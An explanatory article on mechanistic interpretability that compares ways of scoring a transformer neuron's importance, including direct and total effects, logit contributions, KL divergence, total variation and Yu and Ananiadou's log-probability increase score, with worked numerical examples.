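# Measuring a neuron's importance by how much it changes a transformer's output distribution

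## Neurons, logits and the two ways a neuron can change the output

Given a piece of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Almost all large language models are transformers, which are neural networks with a stack of similar layers, each containing thousands of small units called neurons. A neuron's importance on a given text can mean how strongly it activates or how much it changes the output probabilities. The second measure is harder to compute, but it is closer to what people usually want to know, since a neuron can activate strongly without changing the prediction.

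### From a prompt to a probability

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model splits the text into tokens, here roughly one per word, and looks up a vector for each in a table. In the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, each vector has 768 numbers. Each layer then takes its input from the vectors at the token positions and adds its output back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream at a position is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

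Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately and contains the neurons. The prediction comes from the last position only. In the prompt "The capital city of France is", anything the model has computed about France must therefore first reach the position of "is". *Logit Prisms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, follows one such route in Google's small model gemma-2b, which correctly completes the prompt with "Paris". One attention head in layer 15 (heads are units that run in parallel in the attention part) carries information from the "France" position, and *Logit Prisms* finds that the largest contribution through that head comes from the initial vector for "France" itself.

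After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream in a step called the final normalisation. One common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Meta's Llama models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The model then applies the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector e_w for each token w in the vocabulary. The inner product of e_w with the rescaled residual vector is the logit of w, a raw score that can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

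Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and the logits after "The capital of France is" were 4 for "Paris", 2 for "London" and 1 for "a". The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. GPT-2 does the same with 50,257 tokens.

### A feed-forward layer as a sum of neuron writes

A neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. On each input it produces a single number, its activation a. It also has an output vector u, which training has fixed and which is the same for every prompt. The neuron multiplies the two and adds the product to the residual stream. That product, v = a·u, is the neuron's write. The output of a layer with N neurons is then

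FFN(x) = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a_N·u_N

plus a constant vector in models that have bias terms. This is an exact rewriting of the layer, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and it is what makes it sensible to talk about the contribution of one neuron at all. The sums are long. By the layer sizes that Yu and Ananiadou (2023) give in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, GPT2-large has 5,120 neurons in each of 36 layers, about 184,000 in total, and Llama-7B has 11,008 in each of 32, about 352,000.

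Models compute a neuron's activation in one of two ways. In a plain MLP, such as GPT-2's, each neuron has one input vector k. The model takes the inner product of k with the normalised residual vector x, adds a bias and applies a fixed function to the result. This function may be ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, or GELU, a smooth approximation of ReLU whose output falls only slightly below zero. A plain neuron can therefore add a large multiple of its output vector but subtract only a small one.

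Most recent open models use gated MLPs instead. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed several kinds, and one of them, SwiGLU, has become standard: *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that have it. A gated neuron has two input vectors, and its activation is a product:

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where Swish is another smooth relative of ReLU. The second factor can have either sign, and Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, draw out the consequence. If the gate's inner product is 2 and the other is 1.5, the activation is about 2.6. If the other is −1.5, the activation is about −2.6, and the same neuron now subtracts its output vector. A neuron that promotes "Paris" in one context may suppress it in another, so for these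 models the output vector alone does not settle which way the neuron pushes. Everything after the activation works as in a plain MLP, and the sum of writes has the same form.

Because a logit is an inner product, and inner products distribute over sums, each write has its own share of each logit. The logit contribution of a neuron to token w is

b_w = v · e_w = a (u · e_w).

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, call the inner product u · e_w a static score, which depends only on the weights, and call the factor a the dynamic coefficient, which depends on the input. Names for the product vary across papers. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, call it the effective score.

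The final normalisation complicates this a little. The model divides the whole residual vector by a scale s before it computes the logits, so the neuron's actual share of the logit is b_w/s. The scale itself depends on the residual vector, and hence on the neuron. The share is therefore only well defined while s stays put. (The normalisation also has a learned gain for each dimension, which researchers usually multiply into the unembedding vectors beforehand.)

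### Reading the write, or removing the neuron

"How much does this neuron change the output?" can mean two different things. In the three-token example, take a neuron in the middle of the model with activation 2 and a static score of 0.5 for "Paris" and zero for the other two tokens, and let the scale s be 1. The neuron's logit contribution to "Paris" is 1.

One could subtract that contribution from the final logits and leave everything else as it was on the clean run, the model's ordinary forward pass. The logit of "Paris" then falls from 4 to 3 and its probability from 0.84 to 0.67. This is the neuron's direct effect, the change its write makes to the logits when the outputs of later layers are held fixed.

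One can also remove the neuron at its own layer and rerun the rest of the model, so that later layers receive a slightly different input. Suppose one of those layers slightly lowers the "Paris" logit whenever the neuron raises it. With the neuron removed, that layer lowers the logit less, which restores 0.7. The logit ends at 3.7 and the probability at 0.80. The resulting change is the total effect, which here is less than a third of the direct effect in logits. The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. A neuron whose static scores are all zero has no direct effect, but if its output activates a later neuron that promotes "Paris", removing it may greatly reduce the probability of that answer.

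The terms come from the study of cause and effect in statistics. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, adapted them to transformers in a study of a 7-billion-parameter model of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They worked with whole layers, but the definitions carry over to neurons unchanged. Let Y be some measure of the output, such as the logit of the target token (the token whose score one has decided to follow, here "Paris"). Let a be the neuron's activation on the clean run and a′ the value that the experimenter puts in its place. Then:

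- total effect = Y with the activation set to a′ and everything after it recomputed, minus Y on the clean run;
- direct effect = Y with the activation set to a′ and every other internal value put back to what it was on the clean run, minus Y on the clean run.

Both effects are calculated as "after minus before", so a neuron that supports the target token gets a negative number when replacing its activation with a′ removes that support. The choice of a′ (zero, an average, the value from another prompt) is a separate decision. With a′ = 0 and the normalisation scale fixed, the direct effect on a logit is exactly −b_w/s. McGrath and colleagues show that multiplying a neuron's write by the unembedding corresponds to a definite intervention in which the experimenter prevents the rest of the model from reacting.

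Only the residual stream at the last position goes through the unembedding, so a neuron acting at the position of "France" has a direct effect of zero on the next token, whatever it writes there. It can affect that token only through an attention head in a later layer. If a neuron adds information about French cities at "France", and attention later carries that information to "is", a ranking by direct effect will miss the neuron.

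In the last layer the two effects are nearly the same, because only the final normalisation comes afterwards. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects for single neurons in that layer. The researchers set a neuron's activation to its mean and recorded the change in the model's loss (its prediction error), once with the normalisation scale recomputed and once with the scale held at its value from the unmodified run. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed greatly for one unusual group. The effects can differ more in earlier layers, and McGrath and colleagues found that the two measures differed in most layers of their model.

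The direct effect also takes much less compute to measure than the total effect. A single forward pass yields every activation, which is enough to calculate the direct effect of every neuron. Measuring the total effect requires a separate partial rerun for each neuron, or about 352,000 reruns per prompt for Llama-7B. People therefore often use the direct effect, or another score that is quick to compute, to shortlist neurons, and use reruns only to check the shortlist.

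### Why researchers rank neurons, and how the measure developed

Researchers often rank neurons to find where a model carries out some behaviour. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ranked the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and looked for groups that often ranked near the top together. One group of six neurons promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that about a hundred neurons are enough to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects. Other researchers want to change the model, and need to know which neurons to edit and which they can safely prune. Pruning neurons because they are inactive looks risky, since Wang and colleagues found that fewer than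 10% of the neurons inactive on one example stayed inactive on all the others. A ranking also reduces the number of neurons researchers have to explain. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) measured the direct contributions of all 3,072 neurons in one GPT-2 layer to the model's choice of a plausible end year for a span of years, and then examined the top ten closely.

Reading neurons in terms of tokens goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They treated a neuron's input vector as a key that matches patterns in the text, and its output vector as a value that favours certain next tokens. To test this on a 16-layer model, they compared the token that each output vector ranked highest with the token that followed in the passage where the neuron was most active. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers.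 In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but thousands of times the 0.0004% expected by chance. Direct reading therefore seems somewhat informative in the later layers and much less so in the early ones.

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) gave BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each neuron by its estimated effect on the probability of the correct word and kept the neurons that scored highly across several phrasings of the same fact, which left about four neurons per fact. Setting these "knowledge neurons" to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%.

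Geva and colleagues (2022) added the neuron's activation to the token-reading approach. They showed that a write multiplies each token's weight, before softmax normalization, by the exponential of b_w. They also used this to control the model's output. When they strengthened only ten writes in GPT-2, the toxicity of its text fell by almost half.

That weight still has to be converted into a probability. Under the heading "Distribution Change Caused by Neurons", Yu and Ananiadou split the final residual vector into v, the vector one neuron adds, and x, everything else, and compared p(w | x + v) with p(w | x). Since the softmax divides by a total over the whole vocabulary, the difference depends on what the neuron adds to every token's logit. A neuron that adds 3 to every logit has a large b_w for "Paris" but leaves the probability of "Paris" unchanged.

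## Choosing what counts as a change in the distribution

Leaving out a neuron's write changes the model's probability distribution over the vocabulary. Several measures reduce this change to a single number. They can rank the same neurons in opposite orders, so the measure has to be chosen before any computation.

### The candidate measures

The most obvious measure is the change in the target token's probability, p(w) with the neuron minus p(w) without it. The log-probability increase takes the logarithm of both probabilities first, so it measures relative change. A doubling counts as 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) whether the probability goes from 0.001 to 0.002 or from 0.4 to 0.8. Both measures are positive for a neuron that supports the target and negative for one that suppresses it. Both depend on the other tokens only through their combined weight, so if a neuron only moves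 probability from "London" to "Rome", both measures are zero for "Paris".

The logit difference compares the target w with one chosen rival r, for example "Paris" with "London". It equals log p(w) − log p(r), because the softmax divides both exponentials by the same total. It is signed, and it ignores every other token.

A language model's loss at a position is minus the log-probability of the token that actually comes next. Measuring the change in loss therefore doesn't require choosing a target token, and the result is the change in that next token's log-probability with the sign reversed. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss.

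Entropy, −Σ p(t) log p(t), measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. It can be computed without a target token, and the sign of its change shows whether a neuron makes the model more or less certain. But if removing a neuron swaps the probabilities of "Paris" and "London", the entropy stays the same although the prediction has changed.

KL divergence and total variation compare the two distributions token by token. For distributions p and q,

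KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_t p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) )

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_t |p(t) − q(t)|

KL divergence and total variation distance are both zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. They need no target and cover the whole vocabulary, but they have no sign, so a large value doesn't show whether the neuron helped. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare the two in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*. Total variation always lies between 0 and 1 and equals the largest change in the probability of any event, such as "the next token is a city". KL(p‖q) has no upper limit and becomes infinite if q gives zero probability to a token that p allows. KL's practical advantage is that it adds up over a sequence of tokens, unlike total variation.

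KL also depends on the order of its arguments. Some researchers avoid this by using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL of each distribution from their midpoint and cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.69). *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measured it between next-token distributions. In the high-divergence samples the paper examined, the top 20 tokens, from vocabularies of at least 33,000, accounted for over 90% of the total divergence.

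### How a write changes a log-probability

Let x be the residual vector without the neuron and v the neuron's write, and hold the normalisation scale fixed. (For some neurons that assumption fails badly, because they act mainly through the scale.) Let b_t be the logit contribution to token t, already divided by the scale. Then

p(w | x+v) = exp(e_w·x + b_w) / Σ_t exp(e_t·x + b_t),

where e_t·x likewise stands for the scaled logit. Dividing the top and bottom by Σ_t exp(e_t·x) turns the old logits into old probabilities:

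p(w | x+v) = p(w | x) exp(b_w) / Σ_t p(t | x) exp(b_t).

Taking logarithms gives the log-probability increase:

log p(w | x+v) − log p(w | x) = b_w − L, where L = log Σ_t p(t | x) exp(b_t).

L is a kind of average of the neuron's contributions to all token logits, weighted by how likely each token already was and tilted towards the largest contributions. The target token's probability rises only if the neuron's contribution to its logit exceeds L. A constant added to every logit cancels out, since it raises b_w and L equally.

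The contributions to competing tokens matter as much as the contribution to the target. Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers for Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives an example of three tokens with logits [1, 2, 3], where the third token has a probability of 0.67. Adding [1, 4, 5] to the logits raises that probability to 0.88, while adding [4, 1, 5] raises it to 0.95. The third token's logit increases by 5 in both cases, but the first addition also raises the logit of token 2, its closest competitor, by 4, while the second gives that increase to token 1, which started further behind.

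A neuron can raise a token's probability without changing its logit. If the logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the neuron's write adds −2 to the fourth and zero to the rest, then L is −0.81. Each of the other three tokens therefore gains 0.81 nats of log-probability, and the third token's probability rises from 0.24 to 0.53. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures a correct answer's logit relative to the average over all the answer options because some components help the correct answer by lowering the logits of the wrong ones.

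The effect also depends on x, through the old probabilities in L. Suppose a write adds 3 to the target's logit and 1 to every other logit. The target's log-probability rises by about 1.8 if its probability was 0.03, but by only 0.09 if its probability was already 0.9.

This derivation applies to more than direct effects. If b_t is the difference between a token's logit on the clean run and its logit after an ablation, the identity also holds exactly for a full rerun, regardless of how the later layers change.

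### From one token to the whole distribution

The identity gives the log-probability increase for any token. Averaging it over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability when the neuron is present, gives the KL divergence:

KL(with ‖ without) = Σ_t p(t | x+v) b_t − L.

In words, it is the mean contribution under the new distribution minus L. The other direction uses the old distribution and reverses the signs:

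KL(without ‖ with) = L − Σ_t p(t | x) b_t.

The first formula relates KL to the loss. KL(with ‖ without) is the average increase in the next token's log-probability if that token were sampled from the complete model. *Right Reset* (2026), which compares a model's predictions with and without the earlier part of a text, points out that tokens in real text are not sampled from the model. The average change in loss over a corpus can therefore differ from the KL and, unlike KL, can be negative.

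Studies that remove components usually put the unmodified model first in the divergence, so that the tokens it considered likely get the most weight. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) justifies the same choice for compression on the grounds that the goal is to measure how far the original model's decisions have been disturbed. This direction is large when the original model gives "Paris" a high probability and the model without the neuron gives it almost none. The reverse direction is large when the ablated model gives a high probability to a token that was very unlikely under the original.

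The size of a KL value can also be hard to interpret. In an extreme case in Llama-3.1-8B, Shilov and colleagues found that removing one neuron raised the mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37 nats. At 7.37 nats, tokens drawn from the original model are about 1,600 times less likely under the altered model, by geometric mean.

Most neurons have far smaller effects, and for small writes both formulas simplify. Let m and σ² be the mean and variance of b_t under the old distribution. To second order, L is m + ½σ². Adding the write shifts probability towards tokens with large contributions, which raises the mean of b_t to about m + σ². The difference is

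KL ≈ (m + σ²) − (m + ½σ²) = ½σ²,

and the reverse direction has the same limit. So KL is about half the variance of the neuron's contributions, with each token weighted by its probability. Large contributions to tokens that the model would almost never produce count for little.

KL therefore also shrinks with the square of the neuron's write. A neuron with a tenth of the effect on every logit gets about a hundredth of the KL, while its log-probability increase falls only about tenfold. Sorting neurons by KL can thus make the top few look more dominant than they would on a logit scale.

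### Two writes in opposite orders

Yu and Ananiadou illustrate the problem with a vocabulary of four tokens and logits of [1, 2, 3, 4], which give probabilities of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. One neuron contributes [3, 1, 1, 1] and so promotes token 1. Another contributes [1, 1, 1, 3] and promotes token 4. They list the resulting probabilities, and the formulas above supply the other measures:

| Measure | Write [3, 1, 1, 1], target token 1 | Write [1, 1, 1, 3], target token 4 |
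|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 0.032 to 0.197 (+0.165) | 0.644 to 0.930 (+0.286) |
| Target log-probability | +1.81 | +0.37 |
| Logit difference from any rival | +2 | +2 |
| Entropy | +0.22 | −0.64 |
| KL(with ‖ without) | 0.207 | 0.229 |
| KL(without ‖ with) | 0.122 | 0.344 |
| Total variation | 0.165 | 0.286 |

The first neuron matters about five times as much as the second when measured by log-probability. The second matters more when measured by probability, KL or total variation, though only slightly for KL(with ‖ without). The two tie on logit difference. A count of changed top predictions would score both neurons at zero, because token 4 is the most likely token before and after either write.

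The reversal comes from saturation. A log-probability cannot rise above zero. Token 4 starts at −0.44, so no neuron could add more than 0.44 nats, and this one adds most of that. Token 1 starts at −3.44, so it can rise by up to 3.44 nats. Probability saturates near both 0 and 1. A small increase in the target's logit raises p by about p(1 − p) per unit, which is 0.03 for token 1 and 0.23 for token 4. Log-probability rises by about 1 − p per unit, which is 0.97 for token 1 and 0.36 for token 4. The change in the logit difference, b_w − b_r, does not depend on the starting point.

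The same thing happens if we double the first neuron's activation, so that it contributes [6, 2, 2, 2]. The probability of token 1 rises to 0.64. The gain in probability is 3.7 times as large as before, but the gain in log-probability is only 1.7 times as large (3.00 instead of 1.81).

The half-variance formula is inaccurate for writes of this size, giving 0.06 and 0.46 when the true KL values are 0.207 and 0.229. With both writes cut to a tenth, it gives 0.0006 and 0.0046, close to the true values of 0.0007 and 0.0044. The second neuron's KL is then about six times the first's, although the two were almost equal at full size. Scaling both writes by the same factor can therefore change how two neurons compare under KL.

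In a real model, saturation means that the same write raises probability more in late layers than in early ones. Yu and Ananiadou took the residual vector at the last position of Llama-7B before the first layer and after the last, moved from one to the other in 60 equal steps, and recorded the probability of the correct answer at each step. On average, log-probability rose roughly in a straight line over the first 40 steps, while probability rose mostly over the last 20. When they ranked neurons by probability increase, the top ones were all in layers 23 to 31. When they ranked by log-probability increase, the top ones also included neurons from layer 17 onwards.

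### Large KL, small gain for the correct token

A neuron or layer can move a lot of probability without moving much of it to the correct token. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) measured both effects for the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small on about 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, grouping positions by how many of seven usually active neurons in that layer fired. Removing the layer changed the distribution most at the roughly 11,000 positions where none of them fired, with a mean KL of 0.414, but the layer had raised the correct token's probability there by a factor of only 1.15. Where all seven fired, the KL was 0.212 and the factor was 0.85, so the layer had on average made the correct token less likely. Balogh concludes that the layer mainly redistributes probability across many tokens, and that its contribution is mostly noise where all seven neurons fire.

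The perplexity results from the same experiment complicate this reading. At the positions with the largest effect, removing the layer raised perplexity from 5.4 to 7.7, a mean loss of 0.36 nats in the correct token's log-probability, which is not far below the KL. Where all seven neurons fired, removing the layer still raised perplexity by 10%, so by this measure it was useful there too.

The two results are compatible if the factor of 1.15 is one average probability divided by another, which seems likely because an average of the ratios for individual tokens could not be lower than 7.7/5.4, or about 1.43. An average probability depends mostly on tokens to which the model already gave a high probability, while the average log-probability gives much more weight to correct tokens with a low probability. The averaging method may therefore explain much of the apparent gap between a KL of 0.414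 and a factor of 1.15. Even so, KL alone would not show whether the layer was helping.

### Tests of metric choice

The best-known comparison of metrics uses activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and record how the output changes. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a second version of each with a different subject, such as "The Colosseum". They copied MLP outputs from the first run into the second, five adjacent layers at a time, and measured how far this restored the original answer. Earlier work had suggested that the model retrieves the fact at the last token of the subject. Patching at that token had 4.33 times the effect of patching at the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but only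 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. The same interventions therefore strongly support the hypothesis under one metric and give it very little support under the other.

Zhang and Nanda also found that probability can miss components that suppress the correct answer. GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and two of its attention heads are known to work against that answer. In the run that received the patches, the answer's average probability was already down to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. They detected both heads with the logit difference and with KL, but only one with probability, because the other scored −0.022 and their threshold was about −0.027. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005, and they detected both heads with the logit difference but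 neither with probability. The same limit applies to neurons that suppress a token.

They recommend the logit difference and consider KL reasonable. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also trust the logit difference most where metrics disagree. Their main argument is that components add to logits, so a logit scale gives a component the same credit whatever the other components contribute. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference can still mislead, because a run on an altered prompt often begins with a confident wrong answer. Any damage that flattens the distribution lowers that answer's logit, which improves the difference without restoring the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logits of the right and wrong answers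 separately.

Probabilities can also be a better measure than raw logits. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, notes that logits may rise across the whole vocabulary at once and that logit scales differ between models. Probabilities make it easier to see changes specific to the answer and to compare models.

Sometimes the choice of measure makes little difference. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL with a measure based on similarity to an internal reference vector, on a task about capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, and found that nearly the same heads and MLP neurons stood out. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reached qualitatively the same conclusions with KL, logit differences and probability differences. Very influential components probably score highly on most measures. Disagreements between measures should matter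 more for neurons with moderate effects and for suppressors.

### Averages, changed predictions and rounding errors

A researcher who wants to know whether removing a neuron would change the model's top prediction needs to relate these measures to that prediction. By Pinsker's inequality, which *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) applies to next-token distributions, total variation is at most √(KL/2). A small KL therefore guarantees a small shift in probability, but the top token can still change if two tokens are almost tied. *ProvenAI* (2026) derives a minimum KL for any change in the top token. If the original model gives its top token a probability of at least 1 − ε, with ε below one half, a change in the top token requires a KL of at least 2(½ − ε)², which is 0.32 nats for a top probability of 0.9.

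On real models, total variation appears to track changes in the top token better than KL does. Felicio compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies. The share of positions where the top token changed was close to the mean total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. The relation between changed tokens and the square root of KL varied fourfold across models and collections of text, mostly because KL grows with the square of the logit shift, so a few strongly affected positions can dominate its mean. Felicio also compared pairs of compressed models across different base models and texts, using pairs whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. KL was lower for the model with more changed tokens in 11% of pairs, while total variation was lower for that model in 1%.

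Compression disturbs a whole network, so the ratio of 1.05 may not hold for single neurons, but the point about averaging still applies to them. If one neuron has a KL of 0.01 at each of 100 positions, and another has a KL of 1 at one position and zero at the other 99, both have a mean KL of 0.01. Pinsker's inequality limits the second neuron's mean total variation to about 0.007 but allows the first neuron's to reach about 0.07.

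Small KL values are also hard to compute accurately. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, studied the KL functions in PyTorch, the most common library for this kind of work. When two distributions are nearly identical, the standard formula subtracts numbers much larger than the result, so rounding errors can exceed the result itself. They removed connections between components of GPT-2 models one at a time and scored each by KL. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, between 19% and 59% of the scores were negative or wrong by more than 10%. These scores were below about one millionth, so the order of the highest-scoring connections hardly changed. In 16-bit arithmetic on GPT-2 Medium, however, only 38% of the 1,000 highest-scoring connections were correct. Single neurons may well have effects this small, so their scores could have the same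 problem.

Setting negative values to zero hides the problem without fixing it. Yang and colleagues compute KL from the logits instead. With ℓ_t = b_t − L, the log-probability increase of token t, their formula becomes

KL(with ‖ without) = Σ_t p(t | x) [ ℓ_t exp(ℓ_t) − (exp(ℓ_t) − 1) ].

Every term is zero or positive, so the terms cannot cancel. For very small ℓ_t, the bracket is evaluated with a series. Working from logits also avoids a failure that *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports for the small model Pythia-160M, where some probabilities rounded down to zero and made the KL infinite.

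### Matching the metric to the question

For a known answer, such as "Paris", the increase in log-probability is usually the best first choice. It separates supporting neurons from suppressing ones, takes competing tokens into account and still works when the answer starts out unlikely. If the model already gives the answer most of the probability and there is a natural alternative, the logit difference between the two is more informative. The logit difference also suits questions about how the model chooses between two options, since it leaves out neurons that promote both equally.

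KL, with the unmodified model as the first argument, suits open-ended prompts that have no correct answer. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) uses it this way for attention heads. The unmodified model writes a response, and the paper compares the two models' predictions along that same response so that differences in wording cannot build up. A high KL shows that a neuron matters for something on those prompts, and the tokens whose log-probabilities increase then show what it matters for.

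Total variation is better for estimating how often the output would change, especially when comparing averages over different sets of prompts. Finding out whether a neuron helps the model predict real text requires measuring the change in loss. Entropy shows only whether the neuron makes the model more or less certain, and is best read alongside KL because it can stay constant while the prediction changes. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures in any case, since the forward pass takes most of the compute and one pair of runs supplies the logits for every measure.

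## Scoring neurons from one forward pass by log-probability increase

Yu and Ananiadou released a method in 2023, and published it in 2024, that scores every neuron by log-probability increase without a second run of the model. It computes the scores from vectors that the unmodified forward pass already produces. Later papers have used the score, sometimes with important changes.

### The procedure

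Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the target token is "Paris". All the vectors below come from the last position.

1. Run the model once. In each layer, store every neuron's activation and the residual vector that enters the feed-forward step. That vector is h + A, where h is the residual vector at the start of the layer and A is the output of the layer's attention part.
2. Multiply a neuron's activation by its output vector to get its write v, and add v to h + A.
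3. Decode h + A and h + A + v as if each were the model's final residual vector, by multiplying it by the unembedding and applying the softmax.
4. Subtract the log-probability of "Paris" without v from the log-probability with v.
5. Repeat for every neuron in every layer, and sort.

The score is therefore

Imp(v) = log p(w | h + A + v) − log p(w | h + A).

Suppose h + A decodes to logits of 1 for "Paris", 2 for "London" and 1 for "a", which gives "Paris" a probability of 0.21. A neuron with activation 2 and a static score of 0.5 for "Paris" adds 1 to that logit. This raises the probability to 0.42, so the neuron's score is 0.69 nats.

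Yu and Ananiadou also score what they call attention neurons. An attention head takes a weighted sum of short vectors from the token positions and multiplies it by an output matrix. Each column o of that matrix plays the part of an output vector. Its activation is

c = Σ_p α_p (r · h_p),

where α_p is the head's attention weight on position p, h_p is the layer's input at that position, and r is the matching row of the head's value matrix, which produces the short vectors. The write is c·o. Llama-7B has 4,096 attention neurons per layer. Attention comes before the feed-forward step, so the score adds the write to h alone:

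Imp(v) = log p(w | h + v) − log p(w | h).

All the feed-forward neurons in a layer share the same h + A, so sorting them by increase in probability gives the same order as sorting them by increase in log-probability. The logarithm only affects how neurons rank against those in other layers.

One forward pass collects the vectors, but decoding them takes further computation. The softmax requires the logit of every token, so scoring all 352,000 feed-forward neurons of Llama-7B over its 32,000-token vocabulary means computing about 11 billion logits per prompt. Done directly, this takes roughly as much arithmetic as running the model on 7,000 tokens, which is still much less than rerunning it 352,000 times. The static scores u · e_t don't depend on the prompt, so one can also compute them once and reuse them, if there is room to store 11 billion numbers.

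### Why they take the logarithm

Yu and Ananiadou wanted a score for which the importance of a group of neurons is close to the sum of its members' scores. The sum is exact for successive whole layers. If each attention or feed-forward part is scored by the log-probability after it minus the log-probability before it, the intermediate values cancel, and the scores add up to the rise in log-probability from the first vector to the last. Increases in plain probability add up in the same way, so this property is not a reason to prefer the logarithm.

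The method adds each neuron in a layer separately to the same vector, so the neurons' scores do not add exactly. Their logit contributions b_w do, but the correction L (the log of the average of exp(b_t) over the old distribution) does not. When two neurons' contributions are small, their joint score is about the sum of their separate scores minus the covariance of their logit contributions, with each token weighted by its probability before either neuron is added. Two neurons that promote the same tokens therefore have a joint score lower than the sum of their separate scores. One layer of Llama-7B contains about 61 million pairs of neurons, so even tiny covariances could add up to a sizeable error.

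The four-token example illustrates the error for large writes. Doubling the write [3, 1, 1, 1] has the same effect as adding a second, identical neuron. The joint gain in log-probability is then 17% less than the sum of the two separate gains, while the joint gain in probability is 85% more than the sum. Log-probability gains are therefore closer to additive in this example, but still not exactly additive. Yu, who introduced the score in a 16-layer model, plotted the joint scores of groups of neurons against the sums of their separate scores and found a roughly straight, rising line. This is weaker evidence of additivity than equal scores would be, because a straight line can have any slope.

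Yu also argues that scoring by probability is unfair to lower layers, where the target is usually still unlikely and the same logit increase adds very little probability. On Yu and Ananiadou's prompts, Llama-7B's final probability for the correct answer averaged 21.5%. At that level, log-probability still rises by about 0.8 nats per unit of logit, compared with almost 1 nat at the start. Probability rises by about 0.17 per unit of logit at the end, but by only 0.001 when the target's probability p is 0.001. Log-probability has the opposite bias on prompts where the model becomes very confident. Once p reaches 0.95, a late neuron's score is only a twentieth of an early neuron's for the same logit increase.

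The interpolation experiment in Llama-7B, in which log-probability rose earlier than probability, fits this account. Yu and Ananiadou use it to explain why log-probability increase selects neurons from layer 17 onwards, while probability increase selects them only from layer 23. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the experiment follows a straight line between two vectors, which is not the path the model takes through its layers. Also, when they decoded each write on its own, without a residual vector, the top neurons still came from layers 17 to 31, so the writes themselves must partly account for this range of layers.

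### Value neurons and query neurons

A high score identifies a neuron that promotes the answer directly, which Yu and Ananiadou call a value neuron. Other neurons matter because they activate value neurons, though their own outputs may be unrelated to the answer when decoded. Yu and Ananiadou call these query neurons and score them separately.

A value neuron with input vector k takes the inner product of k with the residual vector, which is a sum of earlier writes. Each earlier write v′ therefore contributes v′ · k, which is its query score. If three writes have inner products of 2, 1.5 and −0.5 with k, the value neuron's input is 3, and the first write contributes most of it. The model also normalises the residual vector before computing the inner product, but Yu found that the relationship stayed roughly linear. For an attention neuron, r replaces k.

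Query neurons can act at any position, which makes up for a serious gap in the main score: it cannot measure a neuron at the position of "France". Yu and Ananiadou trace one example in the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of", where the model splits "Duncan" so that "can" is a separate token. A layer-5 neuron activates at that token, and its output helps activate an attention neuron in layer 15 whose top tokens include "basketball" and "NBA". That attention neuron then helps activate a feed-forward neuron in layer 22, which isn't specific to basketball, since its top tokens include "jazz", "rock", "basketball" and "hockey". Yu and Ananiadou think that earlier attention layers had already combined "Tim" and "Dun" with "can", but they didn't test this.

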